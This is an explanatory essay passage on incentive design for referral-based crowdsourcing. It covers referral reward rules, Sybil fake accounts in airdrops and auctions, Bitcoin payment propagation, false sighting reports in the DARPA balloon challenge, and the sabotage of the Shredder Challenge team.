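Rewards for recruiting can also seem unfair to the person who accepts the invitation. Under geometric rewards, new customers get nothing until they recruit someone. *Towards a Fair Allocation of Rewards in Multi-Level Marketing* (Rahwan, Naroditskiy and colleagues, 2014) compares this with the file-storage service Dropbox, which gave both the recruiter and the recruit 500 megabytes of extra space.

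One proposal is to divide the value of each referral using the Shapley value, a standard measure of fairness in game theory. Each person is paid the average of what they add to the group, taken over every order in which the group could form. Suppose Ana invites Ben, and Ben invites Cara. Cara's recruitment depends on all three of them, so whoever comes last in an order gets the credit for it. Each of them is equally likely to come last, so each gets a third of the value.

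The table shows how three rules would divide 3,000 megabytes if Ben also invites Dev. The rewards under the geometric rule are scaled up so that they add up to the full 3,000.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Geometric | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1,167 | 1,167 | 333 | 333 |

Dropbox gives Ana nothing for Cara and Dev, though they would never have joined without her. The Shapley value credits her for them and still gives the newcomers something for joining.

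This analysis measures fairness only among real people. If accounts are free, the Shapley rule is very easy to exploit with fake ones. Ben could invite a fake friend and collect two of the three shares, or 667 megabytes, across his two accounts. The rule is better suited to a service that charges each new customer more than the combined reward that the customer and their recruiters can receive.

### When is it a pyramid scheme?

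Emek and colleagues note that geometric rewards are very popular in pyramid schemes, but they don't address the legal difference. In the United States, a widely used test comes from the Federal Trade Commission's 1975 decision against the cosmetics company Koscot. Under this test, participants in a pyramid scheme pay the company for the right to sell a product and the right to earn recruitment rewards unrelated to sales to the product's end users. The MIT team's offer doesn't fit this description because nobody paid to join.

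You can't tell from a payment formula whether referral rewards depend on real demand, because the formula treats every purchase alike. A $20 referral reward on a $100 product is a form of advertising if people buy the product because they want it. But if they buy it only to qualify for rewards, the money comes from later recruits hoping for the same thing. Fake purchases aren't sales to users either, so tolerating them makes it harder for a seller to show that the demand is real.

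Suppose the product is worthless and the seller pays the uncapped rewards described above. Buyers lose more than $60 each on average, because less than $40 of every $100 goes back to them. If everybody recruits three people until recruitment stops, about two thirds of the buyers are on the bottom level and lose the full $100. Those one level up earn $60 in rewards, so they lose $40. The remaining buyers, about one in nine, make a profit.

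### Fake accounts in airdrops

Airdrops show what happens when accounts are easy to create and each one can earn a reward. In an airdrop, a blockchain service gives away digital tokens to attract users or reward early ones. Airdrops often pay people for using a service, not for recruiting, so they are evidence about fake identities rather than referrals.

In *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025), Luo, Kang and colleagues studied the 2022 airdrop by Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. An account qualified by making at least two transfers totaling $1,000 or more. The reward doubled at $2,000 and tripled at $3,000, but didn't rise further. At the launch price, the top reward was worth about $131 before a bonus for early use.

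This was also a cap, but it encouraged fake accounts. Someone who moved $9,000 through one account could earn $131, while the same sum spread over three accounts could earn $393. A cap on marketing rewards works because a fake customer has to spend $100 and doesn't get it back. But Hop's users kept the money they transferred, apart from fees, and could pass it on to their next account.

Luo and colleagues analysed 3,551 accounts, in 150 groups, that other users had reported and Hop had disqualified. They estimate that 104 groups (69%) would have made a profit, usually less than $10,000, if nobody had caught them. The other groups would have paid more in fees than they received. The sample leaves out anyone who escaped notice, so it can't show how profitable successful cheating was.

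In 83 of the 150 groups, a single account had sent money to more than 80% of the others, which made these groups easy to recognise. Liu (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, trained a program to look for similar traces, such as accounts that receive their first funds, join the airdrop and stop trading at similar times. The data covered 193,701 accounts, of which 23,240 (12%) were labelled as fake. The program caught more than 90% of the fakes, and more than 90% of the accounts it flagged were fake. At exactly 90% on both measures, it would miss about 2,300 fakes in a dataset of this size and wrongly flag about as many honest accounts. Yaish and colleagues note that some cryptographic protocols let people create identities that nobody can link to one another, which cheats could use to avoid detection.

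Luo and colleagues suggest paying people to report fakes, and letting cheats who confess keep part of their reward. In their model, a cheat who may keep 30% confesses only if the perceived chance of getting caught is at least 70%. But the offer could encourage cheating, because anyone whose fees come to less than 30% of the reward could create fake accounts, confess to all of them and still make a profit.

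## What changes when recruits compete for the prize?

In a marketing scheme, Ana loses nothing when a friend buys the product. In the query network, Ben either has the answer or doesn't, so asking him doesn't create a rival. It is harder to get people to spread the word about a task that anyone who hears of it can complete, as in Bitcoin or the hunt for the lost dog when everyone searches the same ground.

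### Why a miner might keep a payment secret

Bitcoin relies on computers in its network, rather than a bank, to confirm payments, as Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011) explain in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*. Somebody who pays for a hotel room in bitcoins sends the signed payment to a few of these computers, which are supposed to pass it on to others. Miners who have received it race to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner confirms the payment and collects any fee the payer attached.

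A miner who hears of a payment with a fee therefore has a reason to tell nobody, because if no other miner knows of it, he will eventually solve the puzzle and collect the fee. The payer has to wait longer, since a single computer at the time would have needed about 60 days to do what the whole network did in ten minutes. Miners also earn newly created bitcoins, but this income shrinks on a fixed schedule, so Babaioff and colleagues expected fees, and the temptation to hide payments, to become more important.

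Bitcoin still relies largely on goodwill for this. According to the *Bitcoin MiCA Whitepaper* (2024), ordinary computers in the network receive no direct payment and may take part for ideological or practical reasons. *On the Incentive Compatibility of Block Propagation in Bitcoin* (2026) finds a similar problem at the next step, when miners pass on batches of payments that other miners have confirmed. Miners who care only about their rewards never gain by doing this, and they lose if it helps a batch spread faster.

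### Paying everyone who passed it on

Babaioff and colleagues propose rewarding the whole chain through which the payment reached the winning miner. The payer chooses a maximum chain length *H* and a reward β for each recruiter, expressed as a fraction of the fee. If the winner is at position *l*, each recruiter gets β times the fee and the winner gets

1 + (*H* − *l* + 1)β

times the fee. The total is always 1 + *H*β times the fee, unless the chain is longer than *H*, in which case nobody gets anything.

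The winner can't gain from fake identities, because the bonus already equals what he could have collected by adding fakes until the chain reached its maximum length. If Ana, as a recruiter, puts a fake between herself and Ben, she collects β twice when Ben or anyone below him wins, but her branch reaches the maximum length one level sooner. If everyone has three contacts, she loses about two thirds of the people below her.

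Whether the fake raises Ana's expected reward depends on how many rivals she has. Suppose the fee is $1,000, β is 0.1 and *H* is 4. Suppose also that Ana heard of the payment directly from the payer and that everyone below her is honest. The table shows her expected reward, with her best choice in bold.

| Miners who know, not counting those below Ana | Tells nobody | Adds two fakes | Adds one fake | Adds no fakes |
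|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only Ana) | **$1,400** | $575 | $292 | $133 |
| 10 | $140 | **$177** | $173 | $108 |
| 30 | $47 | $70 | **$90** | $77 |
| 100 | $14 | $22 | $34 | **$38** |

When only Ana knows about the prize, recruiting others can only reduce her chance of winning it. But if a hundred others already know, she is unlikely to win herself and earns most of her money from the people below her, so she wants as many of them as possible.

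Ana's honesty therefore depends on how far other miners spread the news. Babaioff and colleagues deal with this by repeatedly ruling out dominated strategies, meaning those for which some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. If enough miners know of the payment at the start, adding so many fakes that no room is left to tell anybody is dominated by adding one fewer. Once everyone has ruled that out, the news travels at least one level further, each miner faces more rivals, and adding the next-largest number of fakes becomes dominated too. This continues until the only strategy left is to tell every contact and add no fakes.

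This result is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, but it requires miners to reason through several rounds of which strategies others will rule out. It also depends on the order in which strategies are eliminated. Honesty survives in every order, but Babaioff and colleagues prove only that nothing else survives in at least one order.

They also show that no scheme of this kind can make honesty a dominant strategy if chains may have three or more people. Suppose Ben tells nobody and, if he wins, adds just enough fakes to make the chain three long. If Ana is honest, Ben adds a fake and she gets one payment. If she adds a fake, Ben adds none and she gets two. Honesty is best for her only if the extra payment, which goes to the winner's recruiter in a chain of three, is zero. But then a recruiter in that position has no reason to tell anyone. (The double geometric mechanism doesn't contradict this,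 because its guarantee treats other people's behaviour as fixed, whereas Ben is reacting to what Ana does.)

### What the scheme costs

The payer can start by informing only 15 miners if each recruiter gets as much as the original fee, but the total payment is then *H* + 1 times the fee. Cutting each recruiter's reward to 1/*H* of the fee lowers the total to twice the fee, but the payer must then inform at least 2*H* + 13 miners at the start.

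The final proposal combines the two. Seven of the starting miners get the generous offer, but only for short chains, to create enough competition. The others get the cheap offer for long chains. With at least 15 starting miners, the expected total payment is at most three times the fee.

Suppose everyone has three contacts and the long chains can have up to nine people. The generous offer reaches 91 miners and the cheap one reaches almost 79,000, so the average cost is barely more than twice the fee. But the seven generous branches stop early, so if the payer starts with 15 miners, only a little over half of the miners in the network hear of the payment.

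### Why this doesn't work among friends

The proof assumes that the network consists of separate trees of equal depth, in which all miners have the same computing power and the same number of contacts (at least three). Babaioff and colleagues leave other networks as an open question. The designers of a digital currency have some control over how its computers connect, whereas the organiser of a balloon hunt cannot choose who is friends with whom.

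Suppose Ana's three friends have nobody else to tell. With the same rewards as in the table, she can put two fakes above them without losing any recruits, because her branch would have ended with her friends anyway. If one of the friends wins, Ana collects $300 instead of $100, and the friend's reward drops from $1,300 to $1,100. She gains from this no matter how many other people are searching. Most members of MIT's team recruited nobody, so short branches like this would be common.

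The winner's reward also falls with each recruiter above him. On a public website, Ben would therefore do better to ignore Ana's link, as he would under the double geometric mechanism. In Bitcoin, cryptographic signatures can prevent a miner from removing the people who passed him the payment.

People also share friends, so they may hear the news from several others, whereas in a tree each person can hear it from only one. Ersoy, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Transaction Propagation on Permissionless Blockchains*, consider a tree unrealistic even for Bitcoin and propose a rule that relies on this overlap. The first recruiter gets a fraction *C* of the fee, each later recruiter gets the same fraction of what is left, and the winner keeps the remainder. If Ana adds a fake recruiter, she reduces the winner's share, and a winner who has also heard of the payment through somebody else will credit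 the shorter chain.

This protection disappears when Ana is the only link between two parts of the network. Ersoy and colleagues prove that, in this case, no rule that always pays out the same total fee can both prevent fakes and reward everybody in the chain. To prevent fakes, each person's payment must be at least as large as the combined payments that the person and a fake would get in a chain with one more member. Adding up these conditions for everybody in the original chain counts each payment in the longer chain twice, except the first person's and the winner's. Since the total fee is the same for both chains, the people in the middle of the longer chain must get nothing.

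In a social network, some people would hear the news from many friends and others from only one, and neither proof covers that mixture.

### A lottery in which recruiters choose their cut

In the prize draw mentioned earlier, Chen and Li let participants decide how to divide the money, much as in a fixed-payment contract. The organiser draws the winner at random from everyone who has heard of the prize, and each recruiter decides in advance how much to keep if someone below them wins.

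Suppose ten people know of a $1,000 draw. One of them, Ana, has three friends, who each have three friends of their own. If Ana tells nobody, she expects $100. If she tells her friends but demands the whole prize should one of them win, she expects $308, but they have no reason to tell anyone else. If she instead lets them keep $100, and they tell their own friends but demand that $100 should one of those friends win, there are 12 people below her in the draw and she expects $536.

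Chen and Li require each recruiter to keep at least a small amount. They prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for everybody to tell all their friends and keep only this minimum. This equilibrium survives the repeated elimination of dominated strategies, just as honesty does in the Bitcoin scheme, and if a connected group of friends departs from it together, at least one of them loses. The organiser pays exactly the announced prize. As with fixed-payment contracts, Ana gains nothing by inserting a fake identity between herself and Ben.

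But a fake with its own entry in the draw would raise her chance of winning, so the organiser must be able to check that entrants are real. Chen and Li suggest counting only people who turn up in person or, in Bitcoin, contribute computing power. They also assume everyone has the same chance of winning.

The main proof again assumes a tree in which everybody has at least three contacts. The equilibrium result extends to other networks if each person has at least three "good friends", meaning contacts whose shortest routes from the source of the news all pass through that person. No finite network meets this condition for everybody, so it must hold at least as far as the prize money reaches.

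The lottery also has bad equilibria. If Ana's friends would tell nobody no matter how much of the prize she left them, she loses nothing by demanding all of it, and they then have no reason to start telling people. And if the people who hear first all know one another, they could escape their prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to keep quiet.

Even when everyone else spreads the news, Ana's best choice is to demand the whole prize if she is the only link to a group of people who all know one another. A family or a small club could come close to this, though Chen and Li say that such networks never occur in reality. In their simulations of random networks with 1,000 people, keeping only the minimum was the best choice. But two friends of the same person rarely know each other in a random network, so the simulations are a poor guide to close-knit groups.

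### Auctions that pay buyers to invite their rivals

When the prize is awarded by a random draw, a strong recruit reduces the recruiter's chance of winning no more than a weak one does. When the strongest candidate wins, recruiters have most reason to avoid the strong candidates the organiser wants to reach. Recruiters did avoid them in Chiplunkar and colleagues' experiment in Mumbai, and the researchers estimate that an employer would have to raise the wage three- to sixfold to offset the effect of competition on the ability of the people hired.

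Buyers at an auction also have a reason not to recruit others, because someone they invite may outbid them. In a diffusion auction, the seller therefore rewards buyers for inviting others. Li and others introduced the first such auction in 2017, and it works like a chain of resales. Suppose Cara bids the most and only Ana can invite her. Ana buys the item for the highest bid the seller would have received without Ana. She can then resell it to Cara for the highest bid the seller would have received without Cara, and keep the difference.

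*Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which bidders can value an item at up to 1. Ana would buy it at 0.1 and resell it to Cara at 0.1, earning nothing. If Ana creates a fake bidder who offers 0.9, Cara has to pay 0.9 and Ana collects 0.8. The seller receives 0.1 in both cases, so Ana's gain comes entirely from Cara. If Cara won't pay 0.9, Ana has to buy the item herself, but for only 0.1.

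One response is to work out which bidders must be real. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) note in *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* that only Ana and her other fakes can invite one of her fakes, so a bidder whom two real people can reach by separate routes must also be real. Their first auction ignores everybody who might be Ana's fake when it sets her resale price. Inviters then earn nothing unless the seller has outside information about who is real. They lose nothing by inviting a rival, but they have no reason to do so.

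A second version restores some of the reward by randomly choosing which inviters to credit for bringing in real buyers. In a worked example, two inviters earn 2 and 5 instead of nothing, and the seller's revenue falls from 29 to 22.

### Leaving the sale to chance

Zhang and colleagues solve the problem of fake bidders with a random auction. They put the buyers in a line, and each buyer's chance of winning is the amount by which their bid exceeds the highest bid before them. The first buyer wins the rest of the time. A later buyer who wins pays the first buyer the average of their own bid and the highest bid before it.

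Suppose Ana is first and values the item at 0.2, while Cara is behind her and values it at 1. Cara wins 80% of the time and pays 0.6. Ana's expected gain is 0.52, including the value of the item when she wins it herself. If Ana added a fake bidder between them with a bid of 0.6, Cara's price would rise to 0.8, but Cara would win only 40% of the time, and Ana's expected gain would fall to 0.44.

In a real network, the seller also has to decide the order of buyers in the line. If the seller sorts them by their distance from the seller and breaks ties at random, Ana's fakes always stand behind her and can't move her forward, so she gains nothing from them. The first buyer also pays the seller a sum based on the bids that would have come in without her. With a smaller charge, groups of connected buyers can't gain by colluding either, but the seller earns less.

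Because of the chance element, the item may not go to the person who values it most. The guaranteed average value is half the square of the highest valuation, which is 0.5 if somebody values the item at 1 but only 0.08 if the highest valuation is 0.4.

The remedy also weakens the incentive to invite, because real recruits can't move Ana forward either. Only the first buyer earns anything from the people further back. The first buyer is always one of the seller's own contacts, so someone who joined through an invitation neither gains nor loses by inviting others. Only the first person and the winner can earn anything, as in Ersoy and colleagues' theorem.

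To give buyers more reason to invite others, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the seller fill each place in the line at random, with better odds for buyers who have more contacts. But Ana's fakes would count as contacts too, so the auction would no longer be Sybil-proof.

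## How are false reports and sabotage handled?

Most of the payment rules described so far assume that anyone who reports an answer has the right one, but in a public search people also send in mistakes and lies. A correct sighting could earn $2,000 from MIT and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so people had good reason to report any red balloon they saw. Lies earned nothing from MIT, but rivals stood to gain from anything that wasted its time, because only one team could win DARPA's $40,000.

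Most of the reports MIT received were false. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* counts more than 200 reports, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, 2012) counts 186, of which 62 were true. It isn't clear why the counts differ.

Manuel Cebrian, a member of the MIT team, now thinks that filtering out misinformation was the real challenge in 2009. In *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge*, he says he didn't talk much about this at the time because he "wanted to really sell the recursive structure". This is another reason to doubt that the payments alone explain MIT's victory.

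### How the 2009 teams checked sightings

MIT had no time to build an automated filter and no trusted people around the country to go and look, so team members read the reports and searched for inconsistencies. They relied on three clues:

- **Wording.** Several people usually reported each real balloon, and they described the place differently, by its address, a crossroads or a nearby landmark. Liars also sent several reports of the same place, but tended to describe it identically each time.
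- **Internet addresses.** One report of a balloon in Florida came from the Los Angeles area.
- **Photographs.** A DARPA agent and a DARPA banner accompanied each real balloon, and DARPA had not announced the banner in advance. Most doctored pictures showed a balloon from a distance, with neither.

These checks worked because most liars didn't know about them. Anyone who knew could have varied the wording or hidden their location. Some people did go to more trouble, and MIT received faked photographs of people posing as DARPA officials, according to *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014). The address check could also cast doubt on an honest report, such as one from somebody in Los Angeles whose sister had phoned from Florida.

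Georgia Tech's team tried to speak directly to whoever had reported a balloon, since it is harder to keep up a lie in conversation. When that wasn't possible, team members phoned nearby businesses and asked them to look. Some helped, while others dismissed the request. The team also believed that its promise to give the prize to charity discouraged false reports. This is plausible, but the team may instead have been a less attractive target because it had less publicity.

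The iSchools team had the hardest job because it relied on public posts by people who had no reason to help it. It gave little weight to a lone tweet from a new account with no followers, and more to an established user's photograph with location data. It also sent people to check reported sightings. An observer it had recruited beforehand exposed a faked photograph of a balloon over Albany, New York. Elsewhere, the team called on colleagues, family and friends, who confirmed the balloon in Portland, Oregon, and ruled out a real balloon in Michigan that wasn't DARPA's.

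One rival accidentally published a true sighting in Scottsdale, Arizona, then tried to make the balloon appear to be in another state. The altered story no longer fitted the photograph. The iSchools team identified the poster and roughly where that person lived, then matched the picture to other photographs of a park near the house.

### Making recruiters do the checking

In all three teams, the organisers did most of the checking or arranged it themselves. Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues ask whether payments could shift this work to recruiters. Suppose Ana has recruited Ben, and Ben reports a balloon. In their model, Ana can find out for certain, at a cost, whether he is right. She is meant to drop a false report and send a true one to the organiser. If she passes on a false report, she pays a penalty.

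The model holds Ana responsible for Ben's false report because she chose to invite him and may be the only person able to question him. It doesn't penalise Ben, because it assumes that people who send false reports are mistaken and would send them regardless of the payments.

Ana will check Ben's report if checking costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance that Ben is wrong. UC San Diego's *Making Crowdsourcing More Reliable* suggests $20 for an hour's checking. If two thirds of reports are false, as in Naroditskiy and colleagues' count for MIT, a penalty just over $30 is enough. If only one in ten is false, Ana will be more tempted to assume that Ben is right, so the penalty must be over $200.

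She must also earn enough to make taking part worthwhile. If checking a report costs her $20 and one report in three is true, she needs at least $60 for each true one. MIT offered the finder's recruiter far more, $1,000, but several people reported each balloon and MIT paid only for the first correct report. Ten of the 186 reports earned a payment, so an average report would have been worth about $54 to the recruiter if MIT had been certain to win. If Ana thought MIT's chance of winning was below 37%, checking a report would not have been worth $20 to her.

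Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that, among split contracts, the MIT rule needs the smallest total reward to get recruiters to check. Suppose everyone passes a fraction *s* of what they receive to their recruiter. Ben passes *s* of the reward to Ana, and she keeps 1 − *s* of that, so her share is

*s*(1 − *s*)

Ana's share is largest, at a quarter of the reward, when *s* is one half. Paying her $60 therefore requires a total of at least $240. Varying the fraction by level doesn't help if chains can be any length. To guarantee every recruiter more than a quarter, each person would have to pass on a larger fraction than their own recruiter does. The fractions would keep rising down the chain until somebody had to pass on more than they received.

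This defence of the MIT rule is narrower than it sounds because it covers only split contracts, which fix everybody's share before anyone knows who will report. MIT could see its recruitment tree, so it could have waited for an answer and paid only the finder's recruiter. In the model, this would cost $60 instead of $240, because people report what they know without a reward. In practice, the finder would want to be paid, and recruiters further up would have no reason to pass the message on.

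### Would people recruit only those they trust?

In the basic model, Ana has no reason to be selective about whom she invites, because everyone is equally likely to be right and invitations are free. Naroditskiy and colleagues suggest that this would change if people differed in reliability and their friends knew it, or if invitations were costly, but they leave both cases to future research.

As a rough estimate, suppose Ana has to spend $20 checking each report a friend sends. Inviting that friend is worthwhile only if the chance of a true report, multiplied by Ana's payment for it, is more than $20. With $1,000 at stake, she should invite anybody whose reports are right more than one time in 50. With the $100 that the winning team in the Tag Challenge offered for referrals, she should invite only people who are right more than one time in five. Large referral payments therefore make people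 less careful about whom they invite, unless they lose more from a bad report than the time it takes to check it.

### What the model leaves out

The organiser also needs a way to collect the penalty, since a stranger who joined through a website can refuse to pay. Naroditskiy and colleagues suggest that a loss of reputation could replace the fine on permanent platforms such as Wikipedia and Amazon Mechanical Turk, but members of a team that exists for three days have no reputation on it to lose. UC San Diego's article describes the Tag Challenge as a successful field test of the approach, although the payments it lists include no penalty for passing on a false report.

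Deliberate liars are a bigger problem. One person can pose as both Ana and Ben, and then vouch as Ana for anything Ben reports. Naroditskiy and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the chain would probably have to check such reports. A liar can also contact the organiser directly, so that no recruiter checks the report.

Organisers with many small tasks can test people directly. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) describes mixing "golden sets", tasks whose answers the organiser already knows, into the real work. This catches people who are consistently careless or dishonest, but not somebody who sends a single false balloon sighting and does no other tasks.

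### The attack on the Shredder Challenge team

A false sighting wastes time but leaves the true ones intact. When people work together on a single solution, though, a saboteur can destroy the others' work.

In 2011, DARPA offered $50,000 to the first team to reconstruct five shredded documents, the last of them in about 6,000 pieces. Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan entered with a team based at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). They put the pieces on a virtual table where anybody could move them. If the team won, people would get $1 for each correct match, their recruiters 50 cents, and the recruiters' recruiters 25 cents. Federal News Network reported during the contest that the team had attracted 3,500 people in a week.

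The crowd completed three documents within five days and was among the top three of about 9,000 teams. It coped well with honest mistakes, correcting 86% of errors in under ten minutes, according to Rahwan's *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me* (Nautilus, 2014).

Over three nights, saboteurs scattered pieces that others had joined, piled hundreds on top of one another and moved some out of sight. Before the first attack, 342 people had spent more than 38 hours on the fourth document and made 39,299 moves. One attacker undid all of it in about an hour, with 416 moves. The damage was easy because the team had added a tool for moving many pieces at once, to help people sort them.

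The team twice restored a saved version of the puzzle. It also blocked accounts and internet addresses, stopped people from stacking pieces, required registration and limited everybody to one move every 30 seconds. The attacker opened new email accounts and used a neighbour's wifi. Cebrian told Federal News Network that at least three or four people had taken part in the first attacks, and the sender of an anonymous email claimed to have recruited many more on the message board 4chan. Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist who later spent months on the logs, concluded that two people had done almost all the damage. Many of the apparent attackers were honest users moving pieces quickly to repair the puzzle.

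Restoring a saved version puts the pieces back, but it doesn't restore people's enthusiasm. After the attacks, no new productive member joined, and the crowd was about two thirds as efficient as before and nearly ten times slower to recover from setbacks. The team finished sixth. Stefanovitch, Cebrian and their co-authors concluded that the main harm was to participation, and urged caution about using open crowds for sensitive work in finance or national security.

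The attacks are a likely cause of the decline, but the defences may have contributed. A limit of one move every 30 seconds slows honest people too, and compulsory registration puts off newcomers. The remaining pieces may also have been harder to place. *Competition and collaboration in crowdsourcing communities*, a study of how contestants rate one another, suggests that less skilled targets of sabotage were less likely to enter later contests, while highly skilled targets were more likely to.

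The payment rules in earlier sections don't protect against such an attack, because the saboteurs weren't trying to collect a reward. Paying people to repair the damage could even encourage more of it, since one person could scatter the pieces for a friend to put back. An organiser can do more by limiting how much one newcomer can undo, for example by locking finished sections. The UCSD team had no time to build such limits before it opened, although it started work on a separate table for its best performers.

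### When rival crowds can attack each other

The *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* paper examines whether organisers should expect attacks like this one from rivals, using a game in which two teams compete for one prize. Each team first decides whether to work in-house or open the task to a crowd. A crowd usually does better, though by an unpredictable amount, but the rival can attack it. Both teams then see how well any crowd is doing and decide whether to pay for an attack, which sets the other team back by a fixed amount.

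Suppose both teams use crowds and the trailing team could take the lead by attacking the leader. If both attack, both fall back and the leader still wins. The leader therefore wants to attack only if the trailing team does, while the trailing team wants to attack only if the leader doesn't. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both teams choose at random whether to attack.

Let the prize be 1 and the cost of an attack *q*. If the leader attacks, it is certain to net 1 − *q*. If it doesn't, it wins the full prize unless the trailing team attacks. The two choices have the same expected payoff when the trailing team attacks with probability *q*. By similar reasoning, the leader attacks with probability 1 − *q*. The trailing team wins only when it attacks and the leader doesn't, which has probability *q*². The table shows the results for a $100 prize.

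| Cost of an attack | Trailing team attacks | Leader attacks | Trailing team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| $50 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| $80 | 80% | 20% | 64% |

There is one attack on average, whatever the cost. Making attacks more expensive therefore doesn't reduce their number, but wastes more money and helps the weaker team. Naroditskiy and colleagues conclude that malicious behaviour is the norm in such contests, and that the teams would be best off if attacks were free.

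This conclusion depends on attacks always working. If attacks can fail, a high enough cost deters them. When an attack has an even chance of success and the teams are close enough for it to matter, both teams attack if it costs $20, only the trailing team attacks if it costs $30, and neither attacks if it costs more than $50. The claim that free attacks are best also leaves out the damage to the work, which matters to an organiser who needs a document reconstructed.

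The teams first decide whether to open the task to a crowd, and the damage an attack can do affects that decision more than the attack's cost. If an attack can remove less than half of the largest possible advantage from using a crowd, both teams use one. If it can remove 80%, both stay in-house unless an attack costs at least 94% of the prize, and even then they may stay in-house. This is another reason to limit the damage an attacker can do.

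The Shredder attack is weak evidence for the model. The attacker, whom the journalist calls Adam, was a competitor, but he had solved only two puzzles and didn't expect to win. His email called crowdsourcing "basically cheating", and he later described the attack as mischief. He also argued that a real enemy would try to stop anyone from reconstructing its documents. The winning team used its own software instead of an open crowd and denied any part in the attack.

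An early version of the paper, *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), left laboratory and field tests to future work. The prediction that trailing teams attack more often as the cost of attacking rises especially needs testing, because in equilibrium the trailing team expects to gain nothing from attacking and so has no reason to attack at exactly the predicted rate.

Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* (Oishi, Cebrian and colleagues, 2014) models two teams that compete repeatedly and respond to each other's last action. Of 4,096 possible strategies, 16 were stable under some conditions, and repetition helped the teams when attacks took little effort and were fairly harmless. *Rating Protocol Design for Extortion and Cooperation in the Crowdsourcing Contest Dilemma* (2017) proposes using ratings to reward participants who don't attack. Both ideas suit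 permanent platforms better than a one-day contest.

Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, tested whether strangers would carry out an attack for money. They used one crowdsourcing task to recruit people to attack another, and about a third were willing. A rival team may therefore be able to recruit saboteurs much as MIT recruited balloon hunters.
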